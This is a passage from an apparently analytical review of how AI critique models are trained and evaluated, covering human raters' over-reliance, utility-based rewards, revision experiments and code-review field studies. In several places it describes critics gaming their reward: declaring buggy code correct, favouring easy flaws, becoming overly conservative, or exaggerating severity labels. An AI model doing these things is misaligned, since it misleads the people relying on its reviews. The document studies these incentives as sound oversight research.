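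Book reviews were an exception, where an explanation of the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to trust it less. People can evidently adjust their trust when they see mistakes, but this is of limited use to someone rating comments about race conditions, because mistakes in those comments are hard to see and the rater may never find out which comments were correct.

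### Evidence without a verdict

Some kinds of help cause less over-reliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine ways of helping people check sentences from Gemini's answers. Their assistant searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers varied which parts of this output people saw. The results below come from the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

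| What people saw | Effect where the assistant was right | Effect where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
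| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

The search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. The full output helped more when the assistant was right, but it lowered accuracy enough when the assistant was wrong to cancel the benefit. Two opposing cases, a simple form of debate, neither raised nor lowered accuracy, and people may have ignored them.

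Quotations probably work better because they leave the decision to the reader. They can also be sound when the verdict is wrong, since an assistant may find the right source and then misread it. Results from the other experiments mostly support this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* reports that sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though the sources must be real and relevant. In Si's experiment, people shown only the passages were 54% accurate where GPT-3.5 was wrong. Adding its explanation lowered this to 43%, so evidence may lose some of its value once somebody has interpreted it for the reader.

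The advantage of quotations did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after they had practised, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than working alone. Experienced raters may therefore need different help from beginners, or no help.

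A critic could follow the same approach by showing evidence first and holding back its opinion of how serious the flaw is. CriticGPT quoted the code it criticised, but a quotation shows only what the comment is about. A record of a run that left the wrong balance would show that the flaw is real.

If raters gave credit only to comments with evidence attached, critics would invent fewer flaws, but legibility bias could get worse. The evidence for a poor function name is the name itself, which anyone can see. To record the race condition, the critic has to run the program and get two requests to overlap within a very short time. A critic that couldn't run code would therefore learn to report the name instead of the race condition.

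### Sceptical and trusting raters

None of these experiments asked people to rate critiques or recorded which of several flaws a model reported. They show that people can approve of wrong answers, but not that critics trained on approval report trivial flaws instead of serious ones. An invented flaw is the kind of critic failure closest to a wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

The results even count against the approval model's assumption that raters give no credit to claims they can't confirm. The people in these studies often accepted claims that they had not confirmed and that were false. To allow for this, let q be the chance that a rater accepts a claim they have been unable to confirm. Approval for a true comment is then:

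approval = (p + (1 − p) × q) × v

An invented timing error would earn q × v, with v now the importance it appears to have, if we assume that the rater never manages to disprove it. With the same illustrative figures as before (v = 2 and p = 0.95 for the name, v = 10 and p = 0.15 for the timing error), the three comments earn:

| q | Poor name | Real timing error | Invented timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
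| 0 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.93 | 4.05 | 3.00 |

The real timing error scores higher than the naming flaw once raters accept about one in twenty of the claims they can't confirm. An invented timing error does so once they accept about one in five. Raters more sceptical than this range therefore push a critic towards flaws that are easy to confirm. Within the range, the real timing error scores highest and the invented one scores below the naming flaw. More trusting raters push the critic towards serious claims, whether or not they are true.

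The people in Si's experiment, who agreed with about 65% of the wrong explanations, would be well past that range. Raters of critiques may be more suspicious, especially if they must watch for invented flaws, as CriticGPT's contractors did. Developers could estimate q for their own raters by showing them a mix of real and invented timing errors, all explained equally well, and counting how many of each kind they accept as real within the time limit.

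## Revision experiments: rated quality compared with actual improvement

Developers can train a critic without having anyone rate its critiques by giving each critique to a reviser and rewarding the critic for how much the revised work improves on the original. Several groups have done this since 2025, and some also trained a critic on judgements of the critiques themselves, so the two methods can be compared directly.

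These experiments test the assumption behind helpfulness ratings, that better-looking critiques lead to better work. None of them recorded whether a critic reported easy flaws instead of important ones.

### Critique utility

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu and colleagues define a critique's utility as the probability that a judge prefers a revision based on the critique to the original. They estimate it by sampling five revisions and averaging their scores. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 if the judge rates the two equally good, and 0 if the judge prefers the original.

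Suppose a reviser writes five new versions of the withdrawal function after reading the timing comment. Three lock the account correctly and score 1 each. One only adds a note that the function may be unsafe, and it scores 0.5 because the judge considers it no better or worse than the original. The last locks the account but never unlocks it, so every later withdrawal hangs, and it scores 0. The utility of the timing comment is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5, or 0.7.

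The naming comment could easily score higher. A renaming is hard to get wrong, so all five revisions might beat the original, for a utility of 1. Critique utility measures how often a revision is better but not by how much, so a better name counts for as much as removing a race condition. The yes-or-no helpfulness label in the summary experiment lost the same information. A critic trained on utility could therefore still favour easy flaws, but ones that are easy to fix rather than easy to check.

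Utility also depends on the judge. Yu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, compare each pair of versions in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the version shown first. A judge that missed the race condition might still treat the lock as a needless complication and choose the original.

### Training on utility and training on preferences

Yu and colleagues trained five small critics on 8,000 answers to tasks in dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. Each critic wrote four critiques per answer, and the model that had written the answer revised it in response. The researchers then trained the critics to match the odds formula from the theory section, with utility in place of approval and β set to 0.1. This should multiply the odds of a critique with a utility of 0.9 relative to one with a utility of 0.7 by e², or about 7.4.

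For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of each critic on direct preferences. The same judge model read two critiques of an answer and picked the better one, without any revision. The researchers used the same number of judgements for both kinds of training.

In the test, GPT-4 compared one revision per critique with the original answer. The table gives average utility multiplied by 100:

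| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferences | Trained on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Revisers that tried to improve their answers without a critique scored 72.6. Revisers given critiques from any of the five critics trained on preferences scored within two points of that, so on average the critiques added almost nothing. Llama-3-8B was the best critic before training and the only one that preference training made worse.

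The difference can't be due entirely to GPT-4's preferences, because it also appears on problems with known answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the revisers' first answers were right 17.1% of the time, and revising without a critique raised this to 22.9%. With critiques from Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 25.4% before the critic was trained, 21.9% after preference training and 32.3% after utility training. On the easier GSM8K problems, preference training helped a little (60.8%, up from 58.1%), but utility training helped much more (71.0%).

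Yu and colleagues repeated the utility training with PairRM, a small reward model that picks the better of two answers only 54.2% of the time on a standard benchmark, where guessing would get 50%. The resulting Llama-3-8B critic scored 77.5, well below the 84.3 it reached with Qwen as the judge but above the 72.9 it reached when Qwen judged the critiques directly. Judging revisions was apparently more useful than judging critiques, even with a weaker judge, although PairRM may be more accurate on revisions than on the benchmark.

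### What people preferred

Three PhD students compared critiques from the utility-trained Llama-3-8B with critiques from three other critics, using 200 answers. They also compared the revisions that Llama-2-7B wrote from those critiques. The leads below are the percentage of comparisons that the utility-trained critic won minus the percentage it lost:

| Other critic | Lead when people compared critiques | Lead when people compared revisions |
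|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferences | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 50.5 | 19.5 |

The preference-trained critic's critiques were rated close to the best, 42 points above those of the 70-billion-parameter model. But revisions based on the two critics' advice trailed the best revisions by almost the same margin, with only 3 points between them.

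On question answering, the students preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques by 7.5 points but preferred the revisions from the utility-trained critic by 10. Each task had only 40 answers, so these leads amount to three or four answers and could be due to chance.

Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the judgements. Any two students agreed on 59% to 63% of comparisons between critiques and 74% to 80% of comparisons between revisions. Noise tends to shrink a lead, so it could help explain the 8.5 but not the 50.5. The lower agreement on critiques also counts somewhat against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers, although choosing between two critiques is a different task from checking whether one is true.

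The experiment says less about legibility bias than the numbers suggest, partly because a language model, not people, supplied the training preferences.

A critic with legibility bias would write accurate comments about minor flaws. The preference-trained critics were closer to the opposite, because they were vague and made some false claims. One critique told the reviser to cite academic studies, and the reviser made some up. Another criticised a news article instead of the summary, and a third wrongly described the Danish dish koldskål as a sour soup with pickled vegetables. The critics' low utility therefore shows that a preferred critique can be less useful, but it gives little reason to blame legibility.

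### Better critiques, similar revisions

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in creative and professional writing. They had a language model score critiques without seeing any revision, then measured how much each critique improved the draft. Across 1,000 writing prompts, they changed only the critic or only the reviser.

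Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion raised the critique's score by 0.10 to 0.33 points out of ten, but raised the improvement in the draft by only 0.02 to 0.15 points. Replacing the reviser with a larger one, while keeping the same critique, raised the improvement by 0.31 to 0.56 points. But a larger reviser would probably have improved the draft more even without a critique, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the extra gain came from the reviser using the advice better.

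One case involved a martial-arts story about calligraphy. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and an 8-billion-parameter reviser made most of them. The larger critic proposed coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending, and the same reviser adopted only scattered pieces. The larger critic's critique scored higher than the smaller one's for quality (9.00 versus 8.33) but lower for how closely the reviser followed it (3.50 versus 8.75).

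Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are better. On average, this reviser followed the larger critic less closely but improved its drafts slightly more (by 0.09 points), so carrying out part of an ambitious critique can help as much as carrying out most of a modest one.

They then trained critics with three different rewards, all based on a language model's judgements:

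- The critique-quality reward averages scores for six qualities of the critique, such as how specific it is and whether it concentrates on the most important problems.
- The outcome reward depends only on whether the revision is better than the draft.
- The combined reward, called TAIScore, comes from a judge that reads the draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

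The same 8-billion-parameter model revised every draft. The drafts averaged 72.33 before revision, and the gains were:

| Feedback the reviser got | Gain |
|---|---|
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| None | 0.97 |
| A fixed request for general improvements | 1.01 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 1.49 |
| Critic trained with the critique-quality reward | 1.90 |
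| Critic trained with the outcome reward | 2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 |

About half of the 1.90-point gain would have happened without a critique. Subtracting the 0.97 points gained without one leaves 0.93, 1.14 and 1.81 points for the three trained critics. Mismatched critiques, written for other drafts, were worse than no critique, which shows that the reviser responded to the content of the critiques.

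The difference between the critique-quality and outcome rewards is small and wasn't consistent across tests. When the researchers trained the writing model itself on the improved drafts, the outcome reward produced the better writer on the same benchmark (75.63 against 75.18), but a clearly worse one on a test of creative long-form writing (45.14 against 49.75). TAIScore beat both on each test, so the evidence is stronger for judging the critique and revision together than for ignoring the critique. The critique-quality reward was also a more favorable test of rating critiques than an ordinary helpfulness rating would be, because it explicitly rewarded putting important problems first.

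### Correct criticism that the reviser ignores

A critique can improve work only if the reviser acts on it, which researchers call uptake. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured uptake on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems and compared two ways of organising several copies of the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back with advice. In the group discussion, three equal participants criticised and revised a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission.

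| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by a reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its answer anyway. Someone who evaluated only the reviewers would have picked the system that solved fewer problems. The solver's tendency to keep its answers also protected correct ones from bad advice.

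Yang and colleagues tried to get the solver to act on more of the useful critiques. When they required it to acknowledge each critique, useful critiques changed the next answer even less often (17.5% of the time), and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The solver could meet the requirement by acknowledging the criticism without changing its answer. Placing the critique directly in the solver's working context raised the share solved to 86.3%, but useful critiques changed the next answer only 22.7% of the time, less often than in the original pipeline.

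The two systems differed in many ways, including which components saw the current answer and which had to approve it, so the researchers describe their evidence about the cause as directional. In a smaller test with a different model, Gemma 3, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise and its critiques again had much lower uptake, but the overall ranking of the systems changed, so higher uptake doesn't guarantee better results.

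Low uptake is a problem for rewarding critics by outcome. A critic in this pipeline would often find a real error that the solver then ignored, and it would receive no more reward than if it had written nothing useful. The training signal would then depend heavily on which kinds of advice the solver accepted.

### Rewards from tests and answer keys

For code and mathematics, developers can use a test suite or an answer key instead of a judge to evaluate revisions. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, which rewards a code critic only when the revised program passes every test. The critic and reviser both started as the same 32-billion-parameter model.

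On a set of competition problems, 7.88% of the reviser's first programs passed. Revision raised this to 8.36% with an untrained critic and 11.76% with the trained one. The trained critic's advice fixed about twice as many programs as the untrained critic's (4.73% of the total, compared with 2.30%) and broke about half as many (0.85%, compared with 1.82%). It also raised the pass rate of a stronger reviser, GPT-4o, from 20.61% to 23.03%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 20.97%.

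Revised programs resembled the originals less after the critic was trained with an outcome reward, with an average similarity of 0.31 compared with 0.48 for the untrained critic, although one might expect such a reward to encourage requests for small, safe edits. The strict reward may explain this. Renaming a function never makes a failing program pass, so the naming comment would earn no reward, but it could receive the full score for critique utility.

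But test suites miss some bugs too. An ordinary test of the withdrawal function makes one withdrawal at a time, so the function already passes. The timing comment can't raise the reward and could lower it if the reviser gets the lock wrong, so the critic would maximize its reward by declaring the function correct.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found another weakness in critics trained for mathematics. Critics rewarded for the correctness of the revised answer became too conservative and encouraged the reviser to keep its answer, right or wrong. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This made the critics too aggressive. They helped the reviser fix more wrong answers but did too little to stop it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critics got better at recognising either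 right or wrong answers but worse at recognising the other kind.

Training rewarded caution because one of the revisers was right 66% of the time before any criticism. With that reviser, a critic that approved everything would get an average reward of about 0.66 without finding any errors. No person rated these critiques. CriticGPT also became more conservative during training, and Xi and colleagues' result means we can't assume sceptical raters caused this.

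They solved this by training the critic first on whether its verdict was right, then on the revised answer, with some of the reward still based on the verdict. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter reviser was right 45.7% of the time without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by the CTRL method, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the two-stage critic.

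Rewarding correct verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning, especially when a critic chooses between only two answers. It can pick the better one half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave. *EnGRICH*, which draws on 12,000 human critiques, counters this by rewarding critics for covering key points. Without this reward, 25.8% of one critic's correct verdicts came with critiques that covered at most half of the main arguments in a human critique. With the reward, the share fell to 17.1%.

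When two other models used critiques to revise answers, critiques from the full method also led to larger improvements than critiques from competing methods. Human input can evidently make critiques more useful, at least when people explain what is wrong with the work instead of scoring how helpful a critique looks.

### How the reviser shapes the critic

An outcome reward doesn't remove the limits of whoever supplies the training signal. It replaces the rater's limits with the reviser's. Suppose developers reward each comment by the improvement it adds, measured against what the reviser would have done without it. As before, the timing error has an importance of 10 and the poor name an importance of 2. Any reviser renames the function 95% of the time when told to and never otherwise, so the naming comment always earns 1.9. The other figures are also illustrative:

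| Reviser | Fixes the timing error without being told | Fixes it when told | Credit for the timing comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Competent | 10% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Expert | 90% | 95% | 0.5 |

The critic has a reason to report the timing error only with the competent reviser. With the weak reviser, it has the same incentive as with the hurried rater in the approval model, because it earns little for advice the reviser can't carry out. The critic also earns little with the expert reviser, which hardly needs the warning.

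As with raters, these incentives become a bias only if the critic's eventual users differ from the reviser. This happens, for example, when competent users get a critic trained with a weak reviser or an expert one.

With the expert reviser, the critic's incentive gets worse if developers forget to subtract the improvement the reviser would have made without the comment. Most of the critic's reward would then come from fixes it didn't cause. The naming comment would get 10.9, which is 1.9 for the name plus 9.0 for a timing error that the reviser usually fixes unprompted, and the timing comment would get 9.5.

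In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a critique depended heavily on the reviser. Critiques from the utility-trained Llama-3-8B raised the score of the weakest reviser, Llama-2-7B, from 58.7 without a critique to 82.6. They raised the score of the strongest, Llama-3-70B, only from 87.5 to 89.1, partly because it had less room to improve. Critiques from the preference-trained Llama-3-8B lowered the strongest reviser's score from 87.5 to 82.2.

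An AI may improve its work just by trying again, so an experiment needs a control without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) includes one for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The agents made eight new attempts at each task with a critique and eight without. The gains were substantially larger with critiques in both sets of tasks, so the benefit didn't come only from having another try.

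Kim and colleagues came closest to testing whether a critic picks up its reviser's limits. They trained three copies of one critic, each with a different reviser, and used each to help train the same 8-billion-parameter writing model. The critic trained with that model as its reviser led to a gain of 3.63 points. Critics trained with 4- and 3-billion-parameter revisers led to gains of 2.75 and 2.29 points.

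One would expect that pattern if critics trained for weaker readers held back advice that a stronger reader could have used. But the researchers didn't record which flaws each critic reported, so the critics may instead have reported the same flaws and explained them in ways that suited different revisers. The smallest reviser also came from a different model family, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

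Some training methods explicitly make a critic's credit depend on the reviser. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in posts with images, treats feedback as neutral unless the revision is visibly better. Sound advice that the reviser can't use therefore earns no more credit than empty advice.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses the opposite error, where a reviser succeeds despite a vague or irrelevant critique. It keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check of its content. The content check removes poor critiques that happened to be followed by a correct revision, but a good critique that the reviser failed to use is still discarded because the revised answer is wrong. TAIScore has a similar limit, since it gives credit only for advice that the reviser follows.

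### Written complaints and observed problems

A critique that improves one piece of work may still be a poor guide for future work. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of criticism for websites that AI models had built. Twenty-four people carried out tasks such as finding and buying products, then watched recordings of their own sessions and wrote down any problems. A model that can interpret video looked for problems in the same recordings. The other two sources were an AI agent that used the websites and a model that only read their code.

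A coding agent repaired the websites using each source in turn. The researchers then trained the two models that had built the websites, Inkling and Qwen, on the repaired versions and had them build new ones. An AI agent tested how many tasks it could complete on each website:

| Source of criticism | Repaired websites: Inkling / Qwen | New websites after training: Inkling / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% / 94% | 78.8% / 83.7% |
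| Reading the code | 86% / 97% | 71.7% / 83.2% |
| An agent's use of the website | 86% / 95% | 82.6% / 89.7% |
| Recordings of people | 85% / 94% | 84.8% / 90.8% |
| People's written comments | 83% / 93% | 75.5% / 86.4% |

Criticism from reading the code was best, or tied for best, at repairing existing websites, but after training it produced the worst results for both models. A developer who chose a source of criticism by its immediate effect would have picked the wrong one for training.

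People's written comments did worse in every column than the recordings of the same people. People may have noticed, or been able to describe, only some of the problems they had. The recordings yielded 585 criticisms, compared with 341 in writing. Problems with search and its results made up 26.5% of the criticisms from recordings but only 14.6% of the written ones. If people leave out problems they ran into minutes earlier, a critic trained to imitate their comments will probably leave them out too.

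There are other possible explanations. The video model may have written clearer instructions for the coding agent, or the larger number of criticisms may have mattered more than their source. The differences on repaired websites amount to a few tasks out of 100. People who compared the new websites liked those from the model trained on recordings best, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Participants also described problems themselves instead of rating someone else's critique, so the study is evidence about what people can put into words rather than what they would reward.

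## Field evidence: code review and scientific peer review

In ordinary code review, the developer who judges a critic's comment usually has to act on it too. Developers know the program, can run it and can ask a colleague, so they are much better able than a hurried rater to recognise a timing error. If training on ratings had taught AI reviewers to prefer complaints that are easy to judge, developers should notice too many trivial comments and too few serious ones.

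*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of developers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. The figure was 53% for comments that were too long or complex, and 39% for too many comments. But a survey can't show whether the AI could have found the issues it missed. Records of what developers did with individual comments are more informative.

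### How often developers accept AI comments

Developers usually propose changes to a shared program in a pull request, which others review before the changes are added. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit, a popular commercial AI reviewer, made on pull requests in 239 open-source projects. They used GPT-5.1 to classify the developers' replies. In 36.4% of cases the developer agreed to act, in 7.3% somebody brought in a colleague, and in 56.3% the developer rejected the comment.

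Other studies used different measures. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI tools and counted a comment as resolved if a project member had marked it so on GitHub. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) counted valid comments that led to a change in the code. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports how often engineers accepted comments from a security review tool during a one-week trial at one company. OpenAI's figure comes from Trębacz and colleagues.

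| Reviewer | What counted as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools run through GitHub Actions | The code changed in response to a valid comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool |
| CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, inside OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Codex, Cursor and Copilot | A project member marked the comment resolved | 54.8%, 67.2% and 72.9% |
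| iCodeReviewer, in one production line | Engineers accepted the comment | 84% for C/C++, 71% for Java |

These percentages can't be used to rank the tools. CodeRabbit's figure covers only comments that got a reply, fewer than one in ten of those it made in those projects, so it leaves out developers who fixed a typo or ignored a warning without replying. The GitHub Actions study allows one fair comparison, with human reviewers, because it applied the same measure to them. It found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change.

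### Which flaws developers act on

Lin and colleagues also sorted the comments by type. They didn't record severity, but some of their types resemble the two comments on the withdrawal function:

| Type of comment | Number | Accepted | Discussed with a colleague | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2,351 | 40.4% | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| Documentation | 1,430 | 39.9% | 5.6% | 54.5% |
| Missing or faulty functionality | 13,457 | 36.2% | 7.3% | 56.5% |
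| Timing | 475 | 32.6% | 12.2% | 55.2% |
| A different approach | 3,619 | 32.0% | 8.6% | 59.4% |
| Naming | 5 | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% |

Developers accepted documentation comments only seven points more often than timing comments, a much smaller gap than we would expect if ease of checking decided acceptance. They also referred timing comments to colleagues more often than any other common type, whereas a rater who can't consult anyone has to score them alone. Counting acceptances and discussions together, 44.8% of timing comments got a constructive response, compared with 45.5% of documentation comments.

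Only five of CodeRabbit's comments were about naming, while 76% concerned how the program works. Developers rejected these functional comments about as often as comments on readability and maintenance, but for different reasons. They called 35% of the functional comments invalid, compared with 25% of those on readability and maintenance. They rejected the latter more often because they preferred the code as it was.

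A study at Meta found a reviewer that did favour minor matters. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, used a language model to sort comments into six themes, four of which appear here:

| Theme | Human comments that led to a change | All AI comments | AI comments that engineers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
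| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

The first two columns exaggerate the difference between human reviewers and the AI because the human column leaves out comments that nobody acted on, which may have included many about best practices. Comparing the two AI columns avoids this problem. Security comments were rare in the AI's output but common among the comments engineers acted on, and the reverse was true of comments about best practices. The size of this difference is uncertain because the last column includes only comments that also drew a positive reaction and a reply, and serious comments probably attract more replies.

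The engineers at Meta therefore did not reward the AI for easy complaints. Not all of its excess comments were easy to check, either. Maddila and colleagues point out that comments on code design are often subjective and require deep knowledge of the codebase.

### Why the cause is hard to trace

In Meta's tests, the standard reviewer was Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, given a prompt. Maddila and colleagues describe no training on ratings of its comments. They built a second reviewer from the same model, told it to put correctness, security and performance first, and had it check its own comments before reporting them. On changes with known problems, one of its top five comments pointed to a real defect 9.8% of the time, versus 3.0% for the standard reviewer. Instructions and filtering can evidently change a reviewer's priorities without new training, though both versions missed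 most of the defects.

Imitating human reviewers could also produce too many minor comments. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites earlier research in which 75% of human review comments concerned maintainability and 25% concerned functional problems. In another survey it cites, practitioners ranked comments on functional defects, validation and logic among the most useful, and comments on documentation and visual layout lower. A model that learned from typical review comments would therefore not match what developers say they value, even if nobody had ever rated its critiques.

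The available evidence on commercial products can't show whether training on human ratings makes AI reviewers favor easy flaws. CodeRabbit stores developers' feedback as "learnings" that inform later reviews, so reactions could shape its comments without any change to the underlying model. Lin and colleagues do not report how companies trained those models, and OpenAI does not say what it rewarded when it trained its own reviewer. Even a clear preference for easy flaws in one of these products could therefore come from its prompt, its training examples, a limit on its computation or an inability to find harder flaws.

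### What acceptance leaves out

Accepting a comment takes more work for some flaws than for others. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included an inline code suggestion, replacement code that they can apply directly on GitHub. Developers resolved long, complex comments less often. A new name for `process` fits into an inline suggestion, but fixing the race condition may require changes everywhere the program uses an account. Resolution rates, like critique utility, can therefore favor flaws that are easy to fix.

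Suppose two AI reviewers write 100 comments each. Developers accept 80% of low-severity comments and 30% of critical ones, whichever reviewer wrote them. The severity weights, 4 for a critical comment and 0.5 for a low-severity one, come from *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. The other numbers are illustrative:

| | Low-severity comments accepted | Critical comments accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted comments weighted by severity |
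|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 72 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 75% | 48 |
| Reviewer B | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60% | 72 |

Reviewer A has a higher acceptance rate, but reviewer B led developers to fix four times as many critical flaws. Training on acceptance alone would make reviewer B more like reviewer A.

The weighted score still gives a reviewer no credit for finding a serious flaw if the developer ignores the comment. If 32 of reviewer B's 40 critical comments were correct, developers ignored 20 real critical flaws, which would have added 80 to B's score. The score also depends on who assigns the severity. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit labelled an endless loop "critical", and the developer replied that the server already prevented it. If the weights came from the reviewer's own labels, the reviewer could raise its score by exaggerating the severity of flaws.

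A developer's rejection of a comment doesn't show that the comment was wrong. One developer in Cynthia and colleagues' study answered a warning about timing with "I don't think there's a bug here". The developer may well have been right, but the comment would count as a failure either way. Lin and colleagues likewise relied on developers' replies to decide which comments were false alarms. Trębacz spent an hour investigating a comment that turned out to be correct, which shows how such a reply can be mistaken.

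Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 had a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and found that developers had accepted the advice in 114 of them without marking the comment resolved. In another 25, developers put off a suggestion they considered valid or potentially useful.

The opposite mistake is to count a flaw as fixed when it isn't. A developer might respond to the timing comment by locking the account only while writing the new balance. The commented line has changed, so the discussion can close, but two withdrawals can still read the same balance. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested this mistake on artificial histories of small Python programs. A rule that treated a flaw as fixed once the commented lines had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the flaw was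 still there. A rule that stopped checking after the first successful repair missed every flaw that later came back. Because the histories were artificial, these figures don't show how often either mistake happens in real projects.

Developers' reactions may soon determine which comments their colleagues see. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and suggest using these models to filter comments. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. If the test comments had the usual rejection rate of 56%, this filter would also hide about half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed. Lin and colleagues do not report how serious the issues in those comments were. If they included many timing comments, the filter would introduce legibility bias even if CodeRabbit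 had none.

### Why OpenAI prefers precision

OpenAI's deployed reviewer trades some recall for fewer false alarms because, as Trębacz and colleagues explain, developers bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, even if it works well technically. They think even a correct comment can do more harm than good if it is trivial, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

Users of the deployed code reviewer want few false alarms, even if it misses some errors. The automated checks that OpenAI uses when it trains models to write code have the opposite priority: they should catch as many errors as possible, and false alarms are acceptable. The deployed reviewer can also be instructed to report anything from only the most critical problems to every possible finding. CriticGPT's developers controlled the same trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms with a bonus for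 each comment.

A reviewer can be precise without favoring easy flaws. When the researchers let GPT-5 explore the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer with those tools could check whether `read_balance` locks the account. But if it reported only the problems it could confirm, it would still omit a race condition that its tests didn't trigger.

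By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes needed bug fixes after being merged. That would be better evidence than reactions because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a comment, but they give no figures, and other improvements at OpenAI could have contributed.

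Their recall test uses bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Bugs that people find hard to confirm are therefore likely to be rare in the test, so a reviewer could stop reporting them without losing many points.

### Peer review and the problem of significance

Editors or conference chairs use peer reviewers' criticisms to decide whether to publish a scientific paper. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) classify the usual review criteria by how far anyone can check them when that decision is made. A missing detail is fairly easy to confirm from the manuscript. An error in the method is harder to confirm because reviewers may lack the time, expertise or materials, and nobody can yet verify how significant the result will be.

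In code review, a specialist with enough time could usually confirm a timing error. But in peer review, a system that rewarded only confirmed criticisms would favour complaints about missing details, even if every rater were an expert. Few criticisms would address whether the paper matters, which editors have to judge.

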